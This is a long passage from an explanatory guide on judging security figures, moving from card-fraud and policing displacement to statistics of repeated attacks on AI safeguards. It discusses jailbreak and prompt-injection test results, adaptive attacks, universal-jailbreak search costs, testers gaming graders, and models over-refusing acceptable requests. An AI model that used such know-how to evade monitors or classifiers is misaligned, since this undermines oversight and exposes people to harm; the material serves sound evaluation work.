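According to the guide, displacement nearly cancelled out the direct effect, because for every dollar of in-person fraud that disappeared, 94 cents reappeared in remote fraud.

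That conclusion is much too strong, partly because the calculation only restates the flat overall rate. In-person and remote fraud together make up all card fraud, so when the control is all card spending, the quotient must be near −1 whenever the overall rate stays about the same. It would have been near −1 even if chips had eliminated a billion dollars of fraud while unrelated data breaches added a billion online.

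Card spending is also a poor control, because using it assumes that without chips both kinds of fraud would have grown by 6.5%, as spending did. Both had been growing much faster, by about 18% a year from 2012 to 2015. In the Federal Reserve's separate survey of banks, remote card fraud rose from $1.56 billion to $2.57 billion over that period, and in-person fraud, excluding cash machines, rose from $2.14 billion to $3.53 billion.

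If both had continued at that pace, in-person fraud would have been about $4.35 billion in 2016 and remote fraud about $4.02 billion. Actual in-person fraud was $1.44 billion lower and remote fraud $0.55 billion higher, which makes the quotient about −0.39. This estimate is no more trustworthy than the first, since the survey's 2012 figures come from one month multiplied by twelve, and a three-year trend need not continue. But an equally reasonable baseline cuts the apparent displacement by more than half.

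The quotient can also be very misleading when the direct effect is close to zero. Ratcliffe and Breen applied it to a seven-week police operation in Camden, New Jersey, which put extra uniformed patrols on the worst streets. During the operation, violent crime rose by 7.7% in the target area and 6.6% in the rest of the city, but fell by 54% in the buffer. Dividing by such a small direct effect produced a quotient of −108.5. Someone following the guide would conclude that the patrols were disastrous, although the only large change was the fall in the buffer. The published percentages imply only about 13 violent crimes in the target area before the operation and 14 during it.

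The quotient's sign can also mislead. During the operation, vehicle crime fell by 44% in the rest of the city, 5% in the target area and 2% in the buffer. Because crime fell less in both areas than in the rest of the city, the top and bottom of the fraction were both positive, giving a quotient of 2.3. Ratcliffe and Breen interpreted this as a diffusion of benefits, but the target area had no benefit that could spread. Bowers and Johnson had advised against looking for displacement unless the measure had reduced crime in the target area.

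The quotient worked as intended for the seven weeks after the patrols ended. The four types of crime studied were together 44% lower in the target area than before the operation, 24% lower in the buffer and 8% lower in the rest of the city. The quotient was 0.69, or roughly seven crimes avoided nearby for every ten avoided in the target area.

The evaluator also has to choose the buffer's boundaries. A buffer that is too large picks up crime unrelated to the measure, while one that is too small leaves displaced crime in the control area, which hides the displacement and exaggerates the benefit. In Camden, the researchers asked officers how far an offender would travel, then accounted for rivers, parks and gang territories. The quotient has no significance test, so the evaluator has to test the underlying counts separately.

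### Did chips push thieves online?

*Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) provides the best evidence against a simple story of displacement. In many countries that adopted chips in the 2000s, remote fraud surged straight afterwards. In the United States, the remote fraud rate for debit cards on the Visa-type networks rose from 14.3 to 16.9 basis points in the two years before the 2015 change. It rose by less than 2 basis points over the next two years and by slightly more than 2 over the two after that. The rise did not speed up, as it should have if chips had driven thieves online in large numbers.

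Hayashi suggests two reasons why fraud didn't move online after the US switched to chip cards. American banks and shops already had fairly good tools against online fraud by 2015, because online shopping was much bigger than when other countries switched. Thieves could also still use magnetic stripes and stolen cards in shops, so they had little reason to move. A measure that is easy to get around causes little displacement, so a deployer can't treat a lack of displacement as evidence of success.

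This series conflicts with the Federal Reserve's earlier survey, which found that the remote fraud rate for all debit cards rose by about 3 basis points in one year. Many regional debit networks couldn't supply fraud data for that survey, so the researchers estimated it, and Gerdes and colleagues warn against inferring much from two years. Credit cards accounted for more than two-thirds of card fraud in 2016. Their remote fraud rate rose by a similar amount that year, and Hayashi found no later estimates. Chips probably moved some fraud online, but the 94% from the first calculation is almost certainly too high.

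A figure for all channels avoids the problem of choosing a buffer, but it can rise when spending moves to riskier channels, even if no channel has become less safe. Fraud losses across all debit card payments rose from 7.8 basis points in 2011 to 17.6 in 2023, according to the *Fed report* (2025) from ICBA, a trade body for small US banks. Part of that rise came from shopping moving online, where fraud has always been more common. On the Visa-type debit networks, remote payments grew from 33% of spending in 2011 to 61% in 2021.

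### What criminologists have found

Criminologists have studied displacement for decades, mostly by looking at what happens when police concentrate on a few streets. They usually find that most of the crime doesn't move.

*Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) is the largest review. It covers 65 studies with 78 tests of "hot spots" policing, in which officers focus on small places with a lot of crime. Twenty-seven studies assigned places at random and the other 38 used comparison areas. Crime or disorder fell noticeably in 62 of the 78 tests. Where researchers also measured the surrounding area, they were more likely to find that crime fell there too than that it had moved there.

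Other reviews also found no significant displacement, but their evidence of diffusion is weaker. *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) combined 16 studies and found a significant fall in crime in the target areas. Nearby areas showed no significant change overall, with a tendency towards improvement. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014) looked at measures covering larger areas than hot spots. It found 43 studies, none randomised, and detected neither displacement nor diffusion in the 20 it pooled.

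Individual studies differ a good deal on how much crime moves elsewhere. In Buenos Aires, police guarded 37 blocks with Jewish centres after a terrorist attack. Car thefts on those blocks fell by 75%, with no sign that the thefts had moved one or two blocks away. In Philadelphia, researchers randomly assigned foot patrols to 60 of 120 violent places. Violent street crime fell by 23% where police patrolled. Some crime moved nearby, but less than the patrols had prevented.

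A study in Jersey City was designed to look for displacement. Observed prostitution fell by 45% in one target area and drug dealing by 58% in another, and conditions improved in the surrounding blocks too. The researchers also interviewed offenders, who were reluctant to start again somewhere else.

These results call for caution. Braga and Weisburd ran several of the trials themselves, and Braga and Weisburd (2020) acknowledge that the size of the effect, which the 2019 review called small, raises questions about what to recommend. Most studies also looked for displaced crime only a block or two away. If patrols prevent 20 crimes on one street and all 20 move to a district that has 2,000 crimes a year, the district's total rises by 1%. That total can easily vary by 2% by chance, so a study of the district would find no displacement even though all the crime had moved.

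The bigger difficulty is that these studies mainly look at whether crime moves to other places. Displacement can also involve a different time, target, method or type of crime, and Ratcliffe and Breen note that researchers have studied these changes much less. They cite an exception, a study of customs controls in the Philippines, where importers responded to tighter enforcement mainly by finding other ways to avoid duty.

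### When attackers are likely to move

Street crime moves less than people expect because moving is hard for offenders. An early review of 33 studies found that offenders are least likely to switch to places, times, targets and behaviour they don't know. A drug dealer relies on regular customers, and dealers elsewhere may not tolerate a newcomer. Much street crime is also opportunistic, and someone who would take an unlocked bicycle may not look for another if it is locked.

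Many of the attackers that banks and technology companies face have neither obstacle. Someone with a stolen card number can try a hundred websites in an afternoon, a person refused by one AI model can ask another company's, and professional fraudsters depend on the income. The criminological evidence shows that displacement isn't inevitable, but it would be a mistake to apply its reassuring averages to online fraud. A reader can roughly judge the risk by asking whether the attacker has an alternative that is about as rewarding, needs no new skills and lacks the new protection.

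The British bank figures for 2025 may be an example of displacement, with losses from remote banking fraud down 27% and losses from authorised fraud up 19%. A criminal who can't get past a bank's login can try to persuade the customer to send the money instead. But authorised fraud could have risen for other reasons, and the two totals alone aren't enough to tell.

Displacement can still leave people better off. Attackers generally start with the option that suits them best, so their next choice should bring in less money or take more work. Displacement can also make things worse if the new victims have less protection. British banks refund nearly all victims of card theft, for example, while people tricked into paying can find it harder to get their money back.

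### When the figure is too low

Diffusion of benefits makes a deployer's figure too low, as in the bottom row of the burglar alarm table. Ratcliffe and Breen describe two ways this happens. In deterrence, offenders think they are more likely to be caught, and in discouragement, they expect a crime to take more effort. Both depend on what offenders believe, so they can protect people who don't have the measure.

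Whether attackers go elsewhere depends partly on whether they can see the measure. A burglar who can see which shops have alarms can choose the others. If the alarms are hidden, any shop might have one, so shops without alarms benefit too. A deployer that compares shops with and without alarms will then find little difference, even if the alarms have cut burglary everywhere.

Deterrence also reduces counts of blocked attacks. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 fraudulent payments a month at a bank whose filter stops 900. As criminals learn about the filter, attempts fall to 500, of which it stops 450. Successful frauds have halved, from 100 to 50, but the number the bank can claim to have prevented has halved too. Without a filter, perhaps all 1,000 payments would have gone through. In that case, the filter now prevents 950 frauds a month, but the bank counts only 450.

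The bank can't tell from its own records whether the missing 500 attempts stopped or moved to a competitor. It needs figures from other banks, preferably covering every type of fraud the same criminals could commit. A trade body or regulator that already collects these figures can check whether fraud rises elsewhere when one bank tightens its controls.

The retailer could measure displacement and diffusion directly by choosing some towns at random, fitting alarms in a random half of its shops there, and fitting none in the other towns. It would compare the shops without alarms in the two sets of towns. If those in towns with alarms have more burglaries, burglars are moving to them, and if they have fewer, the alarms are protecting them too. This needs many more shops than a simple comparison, and towns far enough apart that burglars rarely travel between them. An online service could use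 countries or language groups instead of towns, although online attackers cross those boundaries more easily.

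## From a rate per attempt to an attacker's chance of success

Attackers who are stopped often try again, and online another try can take almost no time or money. Most effectiveness figures describe single attempts, such as the share of fraudulent payments a bank's filter blocks, or the share of harmful requests that get past an AI company's safeguard (a measure it uses to stop its model from helping with harm). The fifth check is to convert the rate per attempt into the chance that an attacker who keeps trying gets through.

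If a measure blocks a share *p* of attempts, and each of *n* attempts is independent of the others, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − *p*ⁿ

An attacker who makes 50 independent attempts against a measure that blocks 98.7% of them has a 48% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.987⁵⁰). At a block rate of 95.6%, the chance is 90%. The block rates are only about three percentage points apart, but the second measure lets through more than three times as many attempts.

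| Attempts blocked | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95.6% | 4.4% | 36% | 90% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 98.7% | 1.3% | 12% | 48% | 73% | nearly 100% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 10% |

As long as an attacker's overall chance of success is small, it grows roughly in proportion to the number of tries. Each extra nine in the block rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, therefore lets a measure withstand about ten times as many tries at the same risk.

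Two attack success rates are comparable only if they allow the same number of tries. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI system reads, such as an email or a web page. Attackers beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time on one try. Within 15 tries, they beat Sol 20% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 only 5.9% of the time. Comparing Sol's rate for one try with Sonnet's rate for 15 would make Sol look safer, even though attackers beat it more often when both models faced 15 tries.

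Researchers too sometimes make the mistake of comparing success rates based on different numbers of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which a new attack method succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. The new method had 392 responses to choose from for each request, while the older one had a single response. If each response had only a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of the 392 would be harmful 98% of the time.

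### Tries that resemble one another

If a filter always gives the same answer to the same request, sending that request 50 times gives an attacker no better chance than sending it once. If the attacker doesn't learn from failure, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries at a 98.7% block rate is between 1.3%, when all the tries are effectively the same, and 48%, when they are independent.

Published results tend to fall between those limits. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one try, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The formula gives 38% within ten tries, which is close, and 99% within 100, which is far too high. The attacks probably succeeded easily against some of the test's targets and almost never against others.

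An experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues shows that the success rate per attempt doesn't determine an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once over many attempts. They put 100 harmful requests to Meta's older Llama 2 models under settings that made the answers more or less random. At most settings a single answer was harmful about 20% of the time, but the chance that at least one of 49 answers was harmful rose as the answers became more random.

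Two extreme cases explain the result. If 20 of the 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do, the success rate is 20% whether an attacker tries each request once or 49 times. If each request has a 20% chance of succeeding on every try, the success rate is still 20% after one try but nearly 100% after 49. A deployer can show which case its system is closer to by publishing results for several numbers of tries, such as one, ten and 100.

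None of this affects the total number of successes. If a platform receives a million spam messages and misses 1.3% of them, 13,000 get through, however similar the messages are. The formula matters when one success is enough to do the damage.

### Limits on the number of tries

Each guess at a random four-digit PIN fails 99.99% of the time, but a thief with unlimited tries would be certain to find it within 10,000 guesses. Cash machines keep the card after a few wrong guesses. With a limit of three, the thief's chance of success is 0.03%, so most of the protection comes from the limit.

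Platforms and AI companies can do something similar by closing accounts. If a company blocks 98.7% of harmful requests and closes an account after the fifth such request, each account gives an attacker a 6% chance of success. Getting back to 50 tries takes ten accounts, which is a nuisance if they need only email addresses, but a passport requirement would make it a serious obstacle. Some companies also report users to the police, which may deter a person planning a violent crime more than the block rate does.

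Many people also give up. Suppose 1,000 people want help with something harmful, and the safeguard blocks 98.7% of independent attempts. Nine hundred people stop after two tries, 90 after 20, and ten after 500.

| People | Tries each | Chance of success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 2 | 2.6% | 23 |
| 90 | 20 | 23% | 21 |
| 10 | 500 | 99.9% | 10 |

About 54 of the 1,000 succeed, far fewer than the 50-try calculation suggests. But the safeguard fails against essentially all of the ten most determined people, who may well be the most dangerous.

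### Weak spots behind an average

Two hypothetical AI systems each face ten kinds of harmful request, equally often. System A fails 2% of the time on every kind. System B never fails on nine of them and fails 20% of the time on the tenth. Either system's developer could truthfully report an average failure rate of 2%. The table gives an attacker's chance of at least one success in 20 independent tries.

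| How the attacker uses 20 tries | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| All on one kind of request, picked at random | 33% | 10% |
| Two on each kind | 33% | 36% |
| All on the weakest kind | 33% | 99% |

System B is safer against people who don't know its weakness and far less safe against people who do. Attackers share what they find, so a deployer should expect the bottom row to apply before long. The average is a fair summary only if failures are spread evenly across kinds of request, and readers can't check that unless the deployer publishes the rate for each kind.

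The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested attacks on an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for a user, and found that success rates varied widely between tasks. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* gives results for five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to running a malicious program. On average, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time in one try and 80% within 25 tries. If every attack had a 57% chance on each try, at least one of 25 tries would almost certainly succeed. The average would reach only 80% if, for example, four of the tasks succeeded 71% of the time on each try and the fifth never did.

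Averages over different products can hide just as much. VentureBeat reports that one Claude model resisted all 200 attempts in a coding tool, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when it operated a computer's graphical interface without extra safeguards.

### Attackers who adapt

The formula overestimates an attacker's chance of success when tries resemble each other, but it can underestimate that chance when the attacker learns from failures. If the first try has a 1.3% chance and each failure multiplies the next try's chance by 1.05, the 50th try has a 14% chance. The chance of at least one success in 50 tries is then 94%, compared with 48% under the formula.

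Many tests of safeguards run a fixed list of known attacks, so they leave out what attackers can learn. CAISI measured the difference this makes on an AI agent running a version of Claude released in October 2024. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model, using some of the tasks and keeping the rest for the final test. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on those remaining tasks, and the new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings. The model was the same throughout, so the increase came entirely from the testers' effort.

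That result is not unusual. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published AI defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had near-zero failure rates in their original evaluations. Image-recognition research had the same problem years earlier. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, recounts that a stronger set of tests lowered the scores of all but one of more than 50 defended models.

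A deployer could reasonably argue that a fixed list of known attacks is the right test, because most real attackers aren't experts and only copy published methods. But the list goes out of date as soon as somebody publishes a new method. A figure for a measure that faces adaptive attackers therefore needs a date, even if the measure hasn't changed since. It also needs the product version, since on one of Anthropic's own tests, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against its successor.

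To interpret the figure, readers also need to know how many testers there were, how skilled they were, how many hours and attempts they had, what they knew about the measure, and whether they could change their approach after a failure. "Blocked 99% of attacks" could refer to an afternoon of testing with a downloaded list of attacks or to months of work by specialists.

Public competitions are one way to get that effort. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and succeeded at least once against every model. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. A tester who has to use a fixed list of attacks should therefore get a more demanding test by choosing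 ones that succeeded against the most robust models.

### When a test finds nothing

Deployers sometimes report that no attack succeeded. If the true success rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent trials is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once *f* is larger than about 3 ÷ *n*. The upper end of the 95% confidence range for the true rate is therefore about 3 ÷ *n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After no successes in 1,000 trials, the true rate could still be 0.3%, and an attacker who made 50 independent tries at that rate would have a 14% chance of getting through. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of zero across 129 test scenarios, so by the same rule the true rate could be up to about 2.3%.

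*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to public sets of test prompts. No harmful answers to 520 prompts gives an upper limit of 0.57%, or one in 174, on the rate of harmful answers. A model that gives harmful answers to one prompt in 1,000 would give none on that test 59% of the time. Supporting a claim that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials with no harmful answers, more than anybody is likely to run for one kind of harm.

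These limits assume independent trials, but testers often write many versions of the same prompt. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a family. If 1,000 prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, they count as about 294 independent prompts, and the upper limit rises from 0.3% to about 1%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation, but it is certain that correlation within families raises the limit.

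The correction is much larger for adaptive testing. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each shaped by the response to the last, has run one trial and not 100. If five experts work separately and all fail, the upper limit on the next expert's chance of success is 45%. (The rule of three is too crude for such small numbers, so this uses the exact formula.)

Expert testing can be strong evidence, depending on how often the same experts would break a bad safeguard and how often they would break a good one. If they break 90% of bad safeguards and 10% of good ones, a single failed campaign is nine times as likely with a good safeguard as with a bad one. By comparison, a run of 520 prompts with no failures is only 1.3 times as likely with a failure rate of 0.05% as with 0.1%. Kaur therefore recommends trying the testers on a model known to be breakable. If they can't break that one either, their failure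 on the new model is little evidence that the new model is secure.

A clean result also covers only the kinds of attack in the test. Testers who try 1,000 attacks in English learn almost nothing about attacks in Welsh. Kaur compared two popular sets of test prompts with about 9,000 real user queries and found clear differences, but that doesn't show how well the tests match real attacks. Researchers would need a large public collection of real attack traffic to measure that, and Kaur knows of none.

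### Hours of work and cost to break

If a skilled person can eventually break almost anything, it may be more useful to ask how much work it takes. Some deployers report how many hours testers spent before they found a way through. Burglary-resistant safes have long had similar ratings, in minutes.

Total testing hours are hard to interpret without knowing how long each tester spent. Suppose 400 testers spend 5,000 hours on a safeguard without breaking it. By the rule of three, testers like these would break it no more than about once every 1,700 hours. But the average tester spent only 12.5 hours, and somebody who works for 500 hours may find things that nobody finds in 12. Counting each tester as one trial supports a narrower claim, that a similar person with about 12 hours to spend has at most a 0.75% chance of breaking the safeguard.

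The other common unit is money. In the simplest case, the expected cost of a success is the price of a try divided by the success rate. If a try costs 5 cents and 1.3% of tries succeed, a success costs $3.85 on average. If 4.4% succeed, it costs $1.14.

The calculation has more steps for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer most harmful requests in a field. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a hypothetical economical attacker with a large pool of candidate methods. The attacker tries each method on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. The attacker then tests the remaining methods on the full set of 103 requests, including the first eight, and stops at the first method that works on at least 75% of them.

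To illustrate how the cost adds up, suppose one method in 200 works, one in ten passes the quick screen, and each try costs 5 cents.

- **Tries per method:** 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 on average.
- **Methods tried before one works:** 200 on average.
- **Expected cost:** 17.5 × 200 × $0.05 = $175.

An attacker who skipped the quick screen and gave every method the full test would spend $1,030. Timm and colleagues also raise the estimate when the working methods are minor variations on one idea, because the attacker then has fewer separate weaknesses to find.

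When no method works, the rule of three gives a minimum expected cost. If 1,000 methods all fail, at most about three in 1,000 similar methods would work, so an attacker should expect to try at least 333 of them, which costs about $290 at the same prices. This minimum applies only to an attacker who draws methods from the same pool. Timm and colleagues tested only fixed attacks, not ones that adapt to the model's responses, so an attacker who uses adaptive methods might pay less. They also counted only the price of using the model and assumed that the attacker already had the necessary tools.

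The dollar amounts are therefore better for ranking models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. Removing the quick screen raised the typical estimate for one model about eightfold, but the order of the models stayed the same. The most expensive model to break cost more than a hundred times as much as the cheapest.

A cost to break also means different things for different attacks. Someone who guesses passwords has to pay it again for every account, but someone who finds a universal jailbreak pays it once and can post the jailbreak online, where others can use it at almost no cost until the company blocks it.

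## Test results AI companies publish for their misuse safeguards

AI companies have to decide whether a safeguard is good enough before real attackers have tried it, so most of the figures they publish around a release come from tests. Some tests run a fixed list of attack prompts. Others rely on red-teamers, people who try to break a system so that its developer can fix it. The results usually appear in a system card, a long document about a new model's abilities and risks. Unlike bank fraud, a successful test attack has no victim to report it, so someone has to judge whether each answer would have helped a criminal. Another AI model does most of this judging.

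### Anthropic's first classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two smaller AI models, called classifiers, that read users' messages to Claude and its replies, and end the exchange if it looks harmful. The post and its later update give four results, the last two of which seem to contradict each other.

| Test | System and subject | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated attacks | Later version, chemical weapons | 10,000 synthetic prompts | 86% succeeded without the classifiers, 4.4% with them |
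| Refusals | Later version, ordinary use | 5,000 conversations | 0.38 percentage points more refusals |
| Private bounty | Prototype, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Public trial, February 2025 | Chemical weapons | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | One universal jailbreak |

The bounty hunters attacked a prototype that refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the post. Anthropic then built a usable version, and the 4.4% and 0.38-point figures come from that version. So "over 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak" and "0.38% more refusals" are both accurate, but no single system had achieved both. This is clear from the paper, but the post mentions only that the prototype refused too many harmless queries.

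The 86% is high by design, because Anthropic's researchers combined ten questions about chemical weapons with known attack techniques and discarded every prompt that failed against a model with no safety training. Real attackers are often cruder, so both rates would probably be lower in ordinary use. The relative reduction, 1 − 4.4/86, or 95%, should carry over better. Sharma and colleagues also ran a sample of the bounty hunters' own prompts against several set-ups, which provides a rough check. Claude gave harmful answers to about 14% of them with only its usual safety training, and to 0.5% with the prototype classifiers. That is a 96% reduction, although the 0.5% is about a ninth of the 4.4% from the synthetic prompts. An attack success rate quoted without its baseline depends as much on the prompts as on the safeguard.

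The increase in refusals is 19 conversations out of 5,000, or 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic notes that it isn't statistically significant, but a margin of error that includes zero also includes an increase of at least 0.76 points. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, where a chemical weapons filter would wrongly refuse the most harmless questions. A version with the bounty's wider set of rules wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

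In the bounty, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single method that got answers to all ten forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Usage logs put the testers' hours at an estimated 4,720, with a range of 3,242 to 7,417, so "over 3,000" is the cautious end. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. Sharma and colleagues think many of those answers were less useful than their scores suggest, because testers had learned to exploit the grading.

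One report looked universal at first, but Sharma and colleagues left it out of the count because a fault in the surrounding software had let part of an answer through after the classifier flagged it. That is reasonable in a paper about classifiers, but a reader who wants to know how safe the product was should count the report, because an attacker can exploit faults anywhere in the product.

In the seven-day public trial, four participants got answers to all eight questions, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one.

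Chance could easily explain the difference in universal jailbreaks between the two human tests. If testers found them at the same rate per hour in both, there would be a 44% chance that a single discovery came in the public trial. Chance is a weaker explanation for the four complete sets of answers, since the probability of all four coming in the public trial is only about 4%. The public trial was probably easier. It had fewer questions on a narrower subject, and an automated grader immediately told participants whether an answer counted, which a real criminal would have to find out in a laboratory. The system was probably less strict too, since one that refused 44% of ordinary traffic would have been of little use to the public.

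The 4.4% figure is compatible with the bounty result because the two count different things. The later version let through about 440 of the 10,000 synthetic prompts, but no single technique in the set got answers to all ten questions.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later summarised these tests as a bug bounty programme that had found one universal jailbreak. The public trial offered prizes, so the wording is defensible, but readers of both posts may think that one of them is wrong.

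Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, was disappointed that the bounty looked only for universal jailbreaks, since a method that works on some of the questions also exposes a gap. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a novice trying to make a weapon needs reliable help with many steps in a row. In their illustrative model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting one at every step is 0.6% for a ten-step process and 0.004% for a twenty-step one. But the model treats the steps as independent and assumes that the attacker never finds a missing answer. Willison's objection is strongest for attackers with scientific training, who could get six of ten answers from Claude and then look for the other four in a library or ask another company's AI model.

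### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested four systems in turn. The final one reads question and answer together, and uses a low-compute check on Claude's internal activity to pick out the exchanges that need a closer look. Testers again had eight questions, and an attack counted as "high-risk" if it got sufficiently detailed answers to at least six.

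| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Attacks that worked on all eight questions | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The top row updates the 2025 results. With more testing, people found four attacks on the previous generation that worked on every question. They reported spending an average of 27 hours each.

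For the final version, Anthropic reports more than 1,700 hours of attacks, one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Its rate of 0.005 high-risk attacks per thousand attempts is the lowest of the four, but the test was too small to show much. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 3.7 high-risk attacks and 1.1 attacks that worked on all eight questions. There would be one or no high-risk attacks about 12% of the time, and no attacks that worked on all eight questions 32% of the time. The final version may well be stronger, since its design addresses weaknesses that testers had found in the old one. The human testing alone can't confirm this, and the bounty terms, the questions and the underlying Claude model also changed.

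A footnote about the two-stage version is more informative than any of the rates. Bounty hunters made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak, an attack that worked on all eight questions. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. No universal jailbreak was reported for the final version, but it faced only about a third as many attempts, and Cunningham and colleagues don't say whether the same experts tried to break it.

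The claim of "no universal jailbreak" also depends on how the term is defined. Another footnote in the paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the target questions, and the single high-risk attack on the final version met that definition. The headline claim uses a stricter one, which requires detailed answers to all eight questions. Both definitions are reasonable, but two companies' counts are comparable only if both companies use the same one.

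Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% was a percentage-point increase in refused conversations, measured on a sample of 5,000 under rules about chemical weapons. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the new classifiers would have blocked during a month when they ran on live traffic without blocking anything. Cunningham and colleagues' table includes a closer comparison, the previous generation's 0.073%, which makes the drop 32%. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Still, one query in 2,000 is a low refusal rate, and some of the refused queries were presumably harmful.

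The paper also compares designs on a fixed set of about 7,000 earlier attacks. An attack counted as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, even after some harmful text had appeared, and Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this may understate the attack success rate. They also chose the weights for the parts of a combined classifier based on what worked best on the same test set, which makes the combination look slightly better than it is.

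Success rates can also overstate harm, because an attack that bypasses the safeguards may make the model less capable. Two attacks on the older classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%. Timm and colleagues cite research suggesting that this loss disappears as models become more capable, so it is less reassuring for newer models.

### OpenAI's biological-risk monitor

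In April 2025, OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models with a monitor that reads conversations about biological and chemical threats and can block the models' answers. According to the system card (OpenAI, 2025), the monitor had a recall of 98.7%.

Red-teamers spent about a thousand hours on the models and flagged 309 conversations as unsafe. OpenAI then worked out that the monitor would have blocked all but four of them. With so few misses, the monitor's true recall (the share of unsafe conversations it blocks) could be anywhere from about 96.7% to 99.6% on conversations like these. The calculation also leaves out any dangerous answers that the testers didn't recognise as unsafe.

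The main limitation, which OpenAI acknowledges, is that the exercise didn't simulate attackers who try something new after the monitor blocks them. The company relies on human monitoring to catch those people. The monitor assessed conversations that had already taken place, so no tester had a reason to work around it. The 98.7% therefore measures how well the monitor recognises attacks by people who weren't trying to fool it, and the 48% chance of success in 50 independent tries could be far too low for someone who learns from each refusal.

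OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for the monitor, although a monitor that blocked everything would have a recall of 100%. Another table in the same card shows why that rate matters. It compares how the models handle image requests that people wrote to be difficult. When GPT-4o decided what to refuse, 4% of the results were unsafe and the system refused 14% of acceptable requests. When o3 decided, 2% were unsafe and the system refused 45% of acceptable requests. OpenAI describes the models as performing "at parity", which is fair for the unsafe results but badly wrong for the refusals of acceptable requests.

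The card also shows how much a score depends on the choice of questions. On OpenAI's standard set of harmful requests, o3 scored between 0.98 and 1 in every category. On a second set, which OpenAI wrote to be harder, o3 scored 0.92 overall and 0.82 for threatening hate speech. In one category of the standard set, o4-mini scored 0.93 because it refused 28 of 30 prompts, so refusing the other two would have given it a perfect score.

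### Figures from the autumn 2026 releases

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, a relative reduction of 79%.

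OpenAI doesn't say in the announcement how many requests the set contains, who wrote them or how many legitimate requests Astra refused. It expects the safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch, but gives no figure for it.

The results could depend heavily on where the requests came from. If OpenAI collected them partly because they had got past Sol or earlier models, Sol was bound to score low and almost any new model would look better, much as the retailer's 51 unluckiest shops had fewer burglaries the following year regardless of whether the alarms worked. Known attacks also become easier for later models to resist once their developer has studied them. Astra may still be better than Sol. OpenAI's safety overview for the model also cites internal and external red-teaming for its claim that Astra is "significantly more robust", which OpenAI repeats in the system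 card.

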